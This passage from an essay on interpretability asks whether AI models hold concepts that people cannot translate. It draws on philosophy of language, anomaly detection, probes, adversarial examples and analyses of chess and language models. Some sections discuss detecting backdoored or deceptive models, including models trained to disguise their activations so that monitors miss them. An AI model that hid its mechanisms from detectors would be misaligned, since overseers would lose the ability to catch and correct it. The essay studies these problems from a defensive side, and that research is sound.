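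They also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind is unlikely to capture everything an advanced model does. The model's weights fill terabytes, while such an explanation is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which makes it at least a billion times smaller. If a text that short were enough, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model.

This argument is convincing about explanations of a whole model but not about explanations of particular behaviours. The account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line fits in a paragraph, and nobody expects it to cover the rest of the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott's better argument is that much of a model's size goes towards cases that no simple rule covers. A short explanation will leave out those cases, which are often where accidents happen. For instance, suppressing features labelled "Russian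 language" damaged the model's reasoning in English, an effect the label gave no reason to expect.

They also point to the field's record. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla performed a single task. They found components that seemed responsible, but those components explained the model's behavior less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the returns from a decade of such work as roughly nonexistent. That is too harsh, since even Google DeepMind's disappointed team credits interpretability with showing that models plan ahead and track whether they know facts about a person or place.

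Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend instead studying patterns spread across many neurons and using them to make a model more honest, for example, or harder to jailbreak. But "honest" is a human concept, and meteorologists also use words for the large patterns they study. The argument therefore supports translating these larger patterns more than it supports giving up translation.

### Detecting an unusual cause without naming it

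A probe needs examples of what it should detect, and there may be none for the most worrying behaviours. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed mechanistic anomaly detection for this situation. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a diamond in a vault filmed by cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. In a set of trusted examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. If a thief swapped it for a good fake, the picture would be the same. ARC wants to tell from the model's computation whether the model is predicting a diamond for the usual reason.

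Let f(x) be some property of the model's output on input x, such as how clearly it shows a diamond, and let E[f] be the average over the trusted examples. The researcher first finds an explanation of why f varies as it does on those examples. For a new input x*, the question is how much of

f(x*) − E[f]

the same explanation accounts for. If it accounts for little, something else produced the output, and the researcher flags it. The explanation would be a mathematical object that a computer could apply, so nobody would have to read it. An ordinary outlier detector reacts to strange inputs. This one would ignore a strange input that the model handled normally and flag an ordinary one that it handled strangely.

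The difficulty is defining "explanation". ARC had no adequate definition when it proposed the idea. In a later post, an ARC researcher writes that nobody has stated the idea as a precise mathematical conjecture, and that work on it is mostly on hold.

Others have tried rougher versions. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one list and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another. Their detectors learned from easy questions with correct answers, then had to pick out the faulty mode on harder questions with new names. A typical detector measured how far an activation x was from the average trusted activation μ:

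D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here Σ measures how much the trusted activations vary in each direction, so a deviation counts for more in directions where they vary little. The detectors beat chance on average, but none worked on every model and task. The method with the best averages, which could also use unlabelled test data, scored 0.94 on Mistral 7B and 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. Many scores on Llama's non-arithmetic tasks were close to chance.

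Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, test whether a model's answer to a new input comes from the same mechanism as its answers to the trusted examples. An image model, for instance, might answer "airplane" because it detects an airplane or because an attacker trained it to give that answer whenever a checkerboard patch appears. Their method uses many slightly altered copies of the model rather than its activations, because attackers can train a model to make its activations look normal. For each copy, they measure its error on the trusted examples and its error in reproducing the original model's answer to the new input. If the same mechanism is responsible for both, copies that get worse at one should also get worse at the other, so a weak correlation is a warning.

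The method scored at least 0.98 for every type of backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on) that Keenan and colleagues tested in language models, including models trained to disguise their activations. Their explanation of why it works assumes that the abnormal mechanism uses parameters that hardly affect normal behaviour. That is plausible for a backdoor, but a deceptive model might use much the same machinery to lie as to answer honestly, and ARC expects the two mechanisms to share parts. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), anomaly detection may not need detailed descriptions of mechanisms, but it does need a way to tell where one mechanism ends and another begins, and current tools identify active features instead.

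### Training a model to stay readable

Another option is to change the model so that reading it becomes easier. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, does this with a method called RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors). The developer chooses some content in advance, such as whether each of 64 words appeared in the recent text. During training, simple linear predictors try to read this content from the activation at one layer. Training then minimises

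L_LM(θ) + w · L_φ(h(θ), y)

The first term is the usual text-prediction error of the model, whose parameters are θ. The second is the error of the predictors, which have parameters φ and read the chosen content y from the activation h. The weight w sets how much the second term counts. Because h depends on θ, training adjusts the model itself to keep y readable from h by a linear predictor.

Dingeto tested RECAP on Pythia-160M, a small language model, and measured how much it increased the model's prediction error. When RECAP tracked 64 words, the error rose by 0.010 nats, which is too small to distinguish from zero. This is an increase of about 1 percent in perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between. When it tracked 512 words, the increase was large, at 0.14 to 0.20 nats, or 15 to 22 percent in perplexity.

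To check that the content was readable, Dingeto trained new probes after the model had finished training. They scored 0.97 to 0.99 for the 64 words, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 on a model trained without RECAP. The check exposed a problem in an early version with 512 words. Most words are absent from most passages, so the predictors achieved a low error by always answering "absent", and new probes could read nothing extra. Giving rare and common answers equal weight fixed this.

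These probes can check a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of activations, which often get specific facts wrong. With RECAP, the probes scored 0.96 at ranking true claims about the chosen words above false ones, compared with 0.82 without it. When an adversary replaced true words with false ones chosen to do well on the autoencoder's own test, the probes scored 0.95 with RECAP and 0.51 without it.

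The benefit did not extend to words outside the chosen set, where the RECAP probes scored 0.66 and the ordinary ones 0.70. Dingeto notes that RECAP shows what an activation stores but not what the model uses, and changing the activations at that layer barely affected the model's behaviour. Readability fades within a few hundred steps if the developer keeps training the model without the predictors.

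RECAP has a more basic limit for unfamiliar representations, because the developer has to supply y for the training examples and can do so only for content that people can already identify. RECAP can guarantee that a model keeps certain human concepts readable but cannot reveal what else the model has learned.

### What to do when an alarm goes off

Anomaly detection doesn't have that limit, but an alarm alone gives little guidance about what to do next. ARC suggests shutting the system down and retraining it on the flagged case. It acknowledges that this may not be enough if even a brief shutdown could cause a disaster, or if nobody can tell what the right output would have been.

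False alarms would also be common. Suppose one output in 10,000 has a dangerous cause, and a detector catches every such output but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would raise about a hundred false alarms for each real problem. Many of these might be harmless cases that the trusted examples did not cover, such as a new kind of question. Someone has to work out what was unusual about each flagged case to sort them, which is why Keenan and colleagues expect to pass them to interpretability researchers. Still, interpreting a hundred flagged outputs is much easier than labelling millions of neurons, so the detector would help by showing where translation is worth the effort.

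### Prediction without understanding

In science, understanding is often the purpose of the work. The physicist Mario Krenn expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can't follow, a prospect he calls the "dystopia of future science", according to Newsroom America. He considers it unacceptable because he thinks the whole goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. In *AI's black box problem*, Malone (2026) raises the same worry about answers that people "can't – or don't – understand".

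AI is good enough at physics for the question to matter. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90 percent of a set of unpublished research problems that take leading physicists about a day each. But physicists had already solved these problems themselves, so the result doesn't show that AI's solutions are beyond them.

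In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, the philosopher Boge (2024) describes the case Krenn fears. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from the people around it. Machine learning researchers use the name for a network that succeeds by exploiting some quirk of its data and fails on other data. Boge's "Actually Smart Hans" is a network that gets the right answers from patterns that hold up on new data, but that people can't easily recognise and have no concept for.

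Boge's main example is AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In a 2020 competition, about two thirds of its predictions were as accurate as laboratory measurements. A staff member at the protein-folding game Foldit had said that an earlier version improved prediction but "hasn't directly increased our understanding" of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also notes that such predictions often bring no biological insight, but he sees this as a reason to invest in interpretability and says recent papers show that it can help.

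A defender of the pragmatic view can reply that an accurate protein structure is useful to a biologist whether or not anyone knows how the network found it. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite the statistician Leo Breiman, who argued in 2001 that opaque models can be far more powerful than neat formulas. If scientists had to understand a prediction before using it, they would lose many of the best ones. This reply is persuasive when people can check the answers independently, as they can by measuring a protein's structure in a laboratory. It is weaker when a check would come too late, for example if the prediction is that an AI system will behave well in a situation it has never faced.

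A good test score also can't always distinguish Boge's two horses. If the Google DeepMind team had not noticed the question marks, a probe that relied on them could have scored well on its original data and then missed harmful requests phrased as questions. New test data might have exposed the problem, but only if someone had thought to include such requests. The team caught it earlier by working out what a feature meant.

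## Whether a concept could be impossible to translate

Boge's "Actually Smart Hans" relies on patterns that people have no concept for. People might acquire the concept later, as physicists acquired the concept of a quark, or they might never acquire it. Donald Davidson addressed the second possibility in the 1970s, arguing that nobody could have grounds for believing in a wholly untranslatable system of concepts. Pierucci and colleagues have since argued from mathematics that a network has more possible distinctions than there are descriptions. Neither argument settles whether a given representation in a real model can be translated.

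### Davidson's case against untranslatable schemes

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued against the idea that people from different cultures, or scientists before and after a scientific revolution, might organise the world with concepts too different to translate. He proposed that two groups have different conceptual schemes only if nobody can translate between their languages. Translation fails completely if no significant range of sentences can be translated, and partially if some sentences can be translated and others can't.

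There is a quick argument against the idea that a language could be completely untranslatable. Suppose explorers find creatures that make complicated noises, and every attempt to translate them fails. The failure is evidence that the noises can't be translated, but it is equally evidence that they aren't a language. Davidson accepted this conclusion but thought it needed support, since on its own it comes close to making translatability part of the definition of a language.

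He bases part of his argument on what speaking involves. To treat a noise as an assertion, a listener has to credit the speaker with a specific belief and an intention to express it. It is hard to see how a listener could do that without translating the speaker's words.

Davidson also examined attempts to define a conceptual scheme without mentioning translation. One was that a scheme organises the world or experience. But people organise a closet by arranging the shirts and shoes in it, so a language that organised experience would have to pick out familiar things in familiar ways. Another was that a scheme fits all possible experience, which he thought amounted to saying that it is true. An alien scheme would then be "largely true but not translatable", and Davidson denied that anyone understands truth apart from translation. An English speaker's theory of truth for German, for example,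 has to produce statements such as

"Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white

where the right-hand side translates the sentence on the left.

One objection is that a chain of translations might lead to a language people can't translate. People might be able to translate Saturnian, and Saturnians might be able to translate Plutonian, even though no person could translate Plutonian directly. Davidson replied that people would have to work out that the Saturnians were translating, and would then have reason to doubt their own understanding of Saturnian. The same doubt arises when one AI model explains another's representations, because a person who can't check the explanation can't tell whether it is a translation.

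Davidson's argument about truth seems weaker when applied to a network. A language model's predictions can be accurate, and we can measure their accuracy without translating any of the model's activations. Predictive accuracy isn't the same as truth, but it is evidence that the internal states carry correct information about something.

### Partial failure

In Davidson's example of a local misunderstanding, a friend sees a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl, a similar boat with its rear mast in a different place. The friend may have misjudged the boat or may use the word "yawl" differently. If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, the second explanation is more likely. An interpreter has to work out beliefs and meanings together from the sentences a speaker holds true, and can start only by assuming that the speaker is right about most things, which Davidson called charity. He concluded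 that no principle or evidence can force an interpreter to say that a disagreement is about concepts rather than beliefs, so partial failure of translation doesn't make the idea of radically different concepts clear either.

He did allow that one language may have a predicate with no matching predicate in another. People can make sense of a local gap because they can translate most of what surrounds it.

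This concession matters more for language models than his main argument does. Models learn mostly from human text, and Pierucci and colleagues expect the models' representations to overlap heavily with human categories. An unfamiliar representation would then be a local gap in a mostly translatable system. Davidson's argument against total failure of translation gives no reason to think that every feature in Llama 3.2 1B has an English label.

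### What interventions add to the evidence

Davidson's interpreter knows which sentences people accept and in what circumstances. An interpretability researcher can also change an activation and observe the effect. The effect might be evidence that a pattern means something, even if no one yet knows what it means.

An intervention can show that a network uses a pattern, but a representation also has to track something and, by Harding's criteria, be capable of error. A follower of Davidson could object that nobody can call an activation a mistake without knowing what the pattern should respond to, and that knowing this already requires a translation. On this view, someone who intervenes on an unexplained pattern has found a working part of the network but does not yet have evidence of a concept.

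A language model's task may provide a standard of error, because the text shows whether each prediction was right. Suppose a researcher finds passages where a pattern is off but switching it on improves the prediction, and others where it is on but switching it off helps. If random changes of the same size don't help, the pattern has probably misfired in those passages. The change might instead be compensating for an error elsewhere in the model, but if the result held across thousands of new passages, it would be reasonable to say that the pattern tracks something nobody has identified.

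Davidson didn't consider this kind of evidence, and it weakens the link he drew between finding concepts and being able to interpret them. But it would not show that the concept has no translation, because Claude 3.5 Haiku's character-count features would presumably have passed the same test before anyone worked out what they counted.

### Having an experience and grasping a distinction

Pierucci and colleagues compare their view to Nagel's argument in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) that people can't conceive of what sonar is like for a bat. Yet Nagel could still explain that bats use sonar to distinguish distances, sizes, shapes, movements and textures about as precisely as people do by sight. He also thought a Martian without vision could understand lightning as a physical event.

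A person can therefore grasp a distinction without sharing the experience of the animal that draws it, and translating a representation requires only grasping the distinction. Nagel believed that the structure of human minds might put some facts permanently beyond human concepts, but his examples were facts about experience. They don't show that a network could represent a distinction no person could learn.

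### More than one translation

The philosopher Quine raised a different problem by imagining a linguist among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, someone says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". The linguist then asks "gavagai?" in other situations and notes whether people agree.

*Gavagai again* (Williams, 2008) summarises the problem of translating the word "gavagai", which might apply to whole rabbits, to brief slices of a rabbit's life or to undetached rabbit parts, without significantly changing which sentences are true. Pointing won't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit is also pointing at part of one. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but what the answer means depends on how they translate "the same as". If they translate it as "part of the same rabbit as", the answers will fit the theory that gavagais are rabbit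 parts. Whenever the evidence seems to favour one translation, the linguist can make another fit by changing how they translate other words.

*On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation* (2005) separates two claims in Quine's view, that conflicting translations can fit all the observable data and, more strikingly, that there is no fact about which of them is correct. In later passages collected in a course handout, *Materials for indeterminacy of translation* (2017), Quine describes translation manuals as better or worse rather than right or wrong, and judges them partly by how smoothly conversation goes. He also warns that switching between two good manuals from sentence to sentence may produce nonsense. Nick Bostrom replies in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* that indeterminacy comes in degrees, and that the degree is probably not very high.

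An untranslatable concept would have no adequate translation, whereas Quine's "gavagai" has several, including "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit parts". A listener who adopts any of them will know when to expect the word. Quine's problem is also harder to resolve than Räz's example of a network that might be detecting planes or shiny tubes. A picture of a shiny tube that isn't a plane could settle that case, but no picture distinguishes a rabbit from its undetached parts. Interventions let researchers rule out many labels that they couldn't rule out from behaviour alone, but not separate two labels that imply the same result for every input and every intervention. A similar problem arises when conflicting prose descriptions of an activation allow equally good reconstructions.

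### The argument from counting

Pierucci and colleagues argue that some distinctions have no description. Let Z be the set of all states a network's activations could take at some layer. A property is any way of dividing those states in two, so each property corresponds to a subset P of Z. One subset might contain the states in which a feature for Russian is active, and another might contain states chosen by tossing a coin for each one.

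A description is a finite string of symbols from some alphabet, and may include English, mathematics or computer code. Anyone could in principle arrange all the descriptions in one list, starting with the one-symbol strings, then the two-symbol strings, and so on, in alphabetical order within each length. Every description then has a place in the list:

d₁, d₂, d₃, …

A set is countable if its members fit in such a list. Each description picks out at most one property, so the properties that have descriptions are countable too.

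Now suppose that Z is infinite, as it would be if activations could take any value on a continuous scale. Choose an endless sequence of different states z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, and define a set D by the rule

zₙ is in D if and only if zₙ is not in the set that dₙ describes

D differs from the first described set on whether it contains z₁, from the second on whether it contains z₂, and so on, so no description in the list picks out D. This is the method behind Cantor's theorem, which implies that no list can include every subset of an infinite set. Some properties therefore have no description, and in fact most don't.

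The rule above can describe D because it belongs to a richer language, one that can express what descriptions in the original language pick out. A language that could do this for its own descriptions would lead to paradox. In *Inexpressible Properties and Propositions*, Hofweber (2006) argues that such diagonal arguments lead to paradoxes and do not reveal limits on what a language such as English can express. The count still holds for any one precisely defined language, but a property that one language leaves out may have a description in another.

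Hofweber also considers what people can express by pointing. Ancient Greek had no phrase that meant "tasting better than Diet Pepsi", but a speaker with some Diet Pepsi in front of them could have said "tasting better than this". Similarly, there are too many real numbers for each to have a name, but if context could make "this" refer to any number, then "larger than this" could express a separate property for each one. Hofweber's wider theory of properties relies on this point, and Schindler (2021), in *Deflationary Theories of Properties and Their Ontology*, raises a problem for Hofweber's account of inexpressible properties. In interpretability, a researcher can point to saved activations in the same way. The phrase "closer to this activation than to that one" picks out a property of states without naming either activation or translating the property into human concepts.

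People can have a concept without being able to describe every possibility it covers. In *On the cardinality of worlds*, Schwarz imagines a dart that could land at any point on a continuous board. The board has too many points for English to express each possibility separately, but people still have the concept of where a dart lands and can state its position as precisely as they need to.

### Why real networks escape it

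Most of the properties that the argument counts are irrelevant to interpretability. For example, sorting the states by coin toss defines a property, but no network tracks or uses it, as Pierucci and colleagues accept.

They also accept that real networks have finitely many states, because computers store numbers with limited precision. At 16 bits each, the 2,048 numbers in one of Llama 3.2 1B's activations can take at most

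N = 2³²⁷⁶⁸

different states. N has 9,865 digits, but it is finite. There are 2ᴺ properties, and anyone with unlimited time and paper could describe any of them by listing the states it includes.

When the number of states is finite, every property can be described by listing which states have it, and only a small fraction of properties have a much shorter description. The list takes N bits for N states, one to mark each state as in or out. There are 2ᴺ possible properties, but fewer than 2ᴺ⁻¹⁰ strings are more than ten bits shorter than the list, so fewer than one property in a thousand can have a description that short.

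A network can use only properties that it can compute with its weights, so these properties are not typical ones. For example, the numbers that define the probe for Russian text take up only about four kilobytes. Together with the model's weights, which take up about 2.5 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and a short program to run them, those numbers specify which texts the probe would classify as Russian. Any other distinction that the network draws can be specified in the same way, because the weights are a finite description of everything it computes. No real representation is therefore beyond description in the sense that the counting argument requires.

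### Too long to use

A person could hardly use the weights as an explanation. At six characters a word, someone reading eight hours a day would need nearly ten years to read 2.5 gigabytes of text. A four-kilobyte list of numbers is short enough to read, but most people couldn't tell from it what the probe detects. Some distinctions may have no description that is both informative and short enough for a person to use.

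One way to make this precise is to let ξ be a representation, R a reader, and ε the amount of error that R can tolerate on the inputs that matter. Then define

L(ξ, R, ε) = length of the shortest text from which R can predict ξ, without running the model, with error at most ε

If R can manage a text of length B, then ξ is untranslatable for R when L is greater than B.

The length depends on the reader because people with more concepts can use shorter texts. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives the example of a present-day physicist who arrives in the year 500 with some electronics and struggles to explain how they work. The explanation would have to include the physics a modern engineer already knows. According to the essay, advanced AI will probably develop alien concepts more readily in theoretical subjects than for everyday objects. It notes that people today represent fundamental physics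 very differently from how the ancient Greeks did, but represent dogs in much the same way. Each theoretical concept a reader lacks adds to L until they learn it, after which a new word can replace pages of explanation.

How long a label needs to be also depends on its use. If a researcher only wants to find Japanese text, "Japanese" may be an adequate label for the Llama feature that also fires on pieces of Bulgarian words. A researcher who wants to predict the effect of suppressing the feature in Bulgarian text needs a longer label. For the imagined feature that responds to deceptive promises, musical cadences and legal exceptions, "an expectation gets revised" might be enough to sort examples roughly but not to predict the model's next decision.

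The counting argument doesn't show that any particular representation has a large L. Failing to find a short description after a long search doesn't prove that none exists, although a researcher could still use length as a reason to stop.

A representation with a large L may involve only familiar ideas. Suppose a feature's response depended on 50,000 exceptions, each about the use of one ordinary word. A person could understand each exception, and a computer could apply them all. If the exceptions followed no simpler rule, nobody could hold enough of them in mind to predict the response accurately. The feature would then be untranslatable for a human reader who needed that accuracy, but not for one who only wanted to know what kind of thing it did.

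## Evidence on whether models use concepts that people lack

Philosophical and counting arguments don't settle whether any real network uses distinctions that people have no concept for. Researchers studying image classifiers, chess programs and language models have found patterns that people can't see, activations that match no named concept, and internal activity that isn't expressed in a model's written output. Each finding also has a more ordinary explanation. A pattern may be too faint for human eyes, a layer may already be computing the output, or a tool may have failed to detect a familiar concept.

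### Training on labels that look wrong

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model answer wrongly. In the best-known one, from 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues changed a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and a classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that such changes often carry real information about what a picture shows, whereas many researchers had treated the errors as flaws in the models.

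They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

Here E is the average over images. A feature is robust if it stays useful after an adversary has made the most damaging change δ allowed within some small limit:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature passes only the first test. A faint texture might be one, whereas a dog's ears would normally pass both tests because no tiny change removes them.

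Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are useful for classifying images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, they chose a class at random, altered the photograph slightly until a trained classifier assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now be labeled "cat". They then trained a new network only on these altered photographs, whose labels would look random to a person. The new network classified 63.3 percent of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 95.3 percent for normal training and 10 percent for guessing.

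One rival explanation is that the alterations made the pictures labelled "cat" look slightly more like cats. Ilyas and colleagues cite an estimate by Gabriel Goh that this effect accounts for only a small amount of accuracy. They also ran a version in which every picture of a given class received the same wrong label, so that all dogs, for example, were labelled "cat". A network that relied on visible features would then have learned to choose the wrong class and done worse than guessing, but the network they trained scored 43.7 percent. This is strong evidence that ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that predict the class, and that networks can learn from them.

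### Alien features, lens flares or whiskers

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) asks whether these patterns are real properties that only an "alien" perceiver can detect or artefacts, like lens flares. A flare helps predict that the sun was near the edge of the frame, but someone who took it for an object in the sky would be mistaken.

Buckner connects the question to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before some future time and blue after it. Every emerald seen so far fits "grue" as well as "green", yet nobody predicts that emeralds will turn out blue. Quine answered that evolution had shaped which similarities people notice. Buckner suggests that a network might start from different similarities, some of which could be useful in science. The example also shows that people can understand a concept they don't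 use, since anyone can understand "grue" from its one-line definition.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts by this definition. For instance, a texture typical of sweaters predicts sweaters well, although people rely on other cues. Freiesleben also speculates that there are more useful concepts that people don't use than ones they do. That is plausible, but the definition makes a concept non-human even if people simply haven't started using it yet, as with "smartphone" a century ago. Freiesleben leaves open whether people could understand the non-human concepts that networks learn.

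Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to humans. Their definition doesn't support this, because it measures how small a change to the input can reverse a feature, not whether people can understand the feature. Someone who can't see a faint pattern is limited by eyesight, and software that amplified the pattern might make it visible.

Later work has offered more ordinary accounts. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of visible features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which people have words for. Buckner also describes a study by Zhou and Firestone in which people were shown nonsense images that classifiers had labelled with confidence. They guessed the machine's label well above chance for most of the images. However, those images were plainly visible, so the result provides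 little evidence about changes too small to see.

Gorton and Lewis, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), attribute adversarial examples at least partly to superposition, in which features share overlapping directions. On this account, a small change to a picture can exploit the interference between features, without any extra feature that people lack. More superposition made small artificial models easier to fool, and training real models against adversarial examples reduced their superposition. They accept that there may be other causes, since nobody can adjust superposition directly in a real model. Their account also depends on superposition being common in image classifiers, which Cammarata's retrained networks put in doubt. And interference alone doesn't obviously explain how a network trained on mislabelled pictures learned to recognise real cats.

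*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) combines the two accounts. Training against adversarial examples makes a network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to pack together. In artificial data where the researchers knew which features were non-robust, the network dropped exactly those.

Some adversarial examples involve no useful feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions even the non-robust features that seem useful. If they were as useful as natural features, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, and the paper argues that it cannot.

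The 2019 result still shows that networks can use predictive patterns that people overlook. It is weak evidence that networks use concepts people lack, mainly because the experiment never isolates a single pattern that someone could try to translate.

### Chess ideas that fade in deeper layers

Chess players have named many of the ideas they use, so researchers can check whether a chess network represents them. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They picked six standard ideas, including control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where enemy pawns can't attack a knight).

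The positions came from a collection of 1,500 that experts had labelled by theme. For each position, the researchers recorded the network's activations for the move it chose. They trained probes to separate positions that showed a given idea from positions that didn't. In the early layers, the best probes were right about 80 to 85 percent of the time. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to 50 to 65 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent if the two groups were the same size. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's representations drift away from human thinking as they become better suited to winning games.

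A simpler reading is that the late layers are preparing the move. By layer 15 the network may already have used the fact that a knight has a good outpost and kept only a preference for moving the knight there. "Knight to e5" is as human a concept as "outpost". Lomasov and colleagues write that deeper layers "optimize purely for move prediction", which fits this reading at least as well as their own.

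The high early scores also need checking, because layer 2 is close to the raw description of the board, and a probe can work out a good deal about pawns and the centre from where the pieces stand. Training the same probes directly on the board would show how much the network adds. A more flexible probe might also find ideas that the late layers store in a more complex form. The researchers tried one that read the whole position at once, and it too lost accuracy with depth. But it averaged only 57 to 67 percent on the six ideas in standard chess, so its failure in late layers is weak evidence that the ideas are missing there.

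The study also treats layer depth as a measure of playing strength. But layers 2 and 15 are parts of the same player, so comparing them can't show that stronger players think less like people.

Lomasov and colleagues also had experts label 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. Probes trained on standard chess were less accurate on these positions, with accuracy for knight outposts falling from 84 to 72 percent. The researchers take this as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns, which would make its concept of an outpost narrower than the human one. A narrower version of a human concept is easier to translate than an unfamiliar one, since "outpost, in familiar kinds of position" may describe it well enough.

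Researchers could decide between the readings by probing the late layers for the chosen move and then checking whether anything left over affects play. The AlphaZero study looked directly for concepts that were rare in human games, and grandmasters did better after studying them. This study is better evidence of concepts that people lacked, although the grandmasters' improvement suggests that people could learn them.

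### The words a model is ready to say

For language models, much of the recent discussion is about how little of their activity turns into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which finds activation patterns that make the model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later.

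Let h be the activation at some layer and token. The researchers work out how a tiny change in each number in h would change each number in the final layer, at that token and at every later one. These effects form a table called a Jacobian. They average the tables over a thousand varied prompts to get a single table J for the layer, then compute

scores = W · norm(Jh)

where norm is a rescaling step and W is the model's own table for turning final activations into a score for each word or piece of a word. The highest scores give a short list of words. Averaging removes effects that depend on one particular prompt and keeps the words that the activation would tend to bring out in general.

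*J-Space* (2026), an explainer that tries the lens on a small Google model, uses the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" ranks first in layers 22 to 24 of 34, although the word isn't in the prompt. The Anthropic researchers found a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and when they replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model, its answer for the number of legs changed from 8 to 6.

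The researchers then measured how much of an activation these patterns account for. They rebuilt activations from the patterns that were meaningfully active, typically about 25 at a time, and then from the same number of random directions. The lens patterns explained more of the variance, but the difference never exceeded 10 percent in any layer they measured. This does not establish that the remaining nine tenths is thought without human words.

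The paper's own experiments count against that. The researchers built a vector for each of many ordinary concepts by asking the model to "Tell me about" the concept and subtracting the average activation for a hundred others. Only 6 to 7 percent of a typical vector's variance lay within the lens patterns, so most of what the model represents about a concept falls outside them even when the concept has a common English name. The small part inside has most of the effect on the model's reports about itself. When the researchers used that part to swap the item represented in the model's activations for another, the new item reached the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they used the part outside. The lens therefore separates content the model is ready to report from other content, and people have concepts for much of both.

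Line breaks show the same thing. Claude can break a line at the right place without any count appearing in the lens, but when it is told to count characters silently, "forty" appears in the lens after a line of forty characters. The count was present and could be described in both cases, and Gurnee and colleagues had already described it in their earlier study of the curve. The new paper also finds that the sparse autoencoder features outside the lens patterns mostly concern syntax and bookkeeping.

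Variance is also a poor measure of how much information a model's activations carry. Suppose one number in an activation is always 10 or −10 and another is always 1 or −1, with each value equally likely and the two numbers independent. Each number can record the answer to one yes-or-no question. But their variances are 100 and 1, so the first accounts for about 99 percent of the total. Most of the variance in a model's activations could come from something as mundane as a word's position in the text.

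The word lists that researchers couldn't interpret in the Jacobian lens paper are more interesting for a search for unfamiliar concepts. The researchers offer three explanations. The averaging may have produced noise. The concept may have no single-word name, as with "prompt injection", which appears only as two separate words. Or the lists may contain something real that the researchers failed to recognise. Nobody has sorted the lists by explanation, so their number isn't evidence of unfamiliar concepts either.

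The lens results from language models suggest a possible explanation for the chess result. In a language model's last few layers, the words the lens lists usually switch from ideas related to the task to the next word of the output. When Claude copied a sentence containing "crookedly" while thinking about citrus fruit, the lens listed "orange" in the middle layers and the ending "edly" in the last ones. If the chess network works the same way, its late layers would lose human concepts because they are preparing the output, not because they use concepts that people lack.

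### What an autoencoder leaves out

Sparse autoencoders leave a different remainder. Researchers usually score the approximation x̂ by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average of |x − x̂|²) / (average of |x − x̄|²)

where x̄ is the average activation. A perfect copy scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. An autoencoder that scores 0.8 leaves a fifth of the variance unexplained, and no feature label covers that fifth.

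The size of the remainder depends on the autoencoder as well as on the model. If a token needed 40 features and the autoencoder could use only 32, as in Andrylie and colleagues' study, the other eight would end up in the remainder, whether they represented Russian grammar or something people have no concept for. A larger dictionary or a higher limit on features per token would usually shrink the remainder without any change to the model. Curved representations, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's representation of character count, also add to the remainder, because the autoencoder approximates them with straight directions and any mismatch counts as error.

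Some of the information that autoencoders lose is both important to the model and familiar to people. Bushnaq's estimate of how much this loss damages a model's predictions shows that the model was using the lost information. In Google DeepMind's test, the loss included information about harmful intent, which people already have words for.

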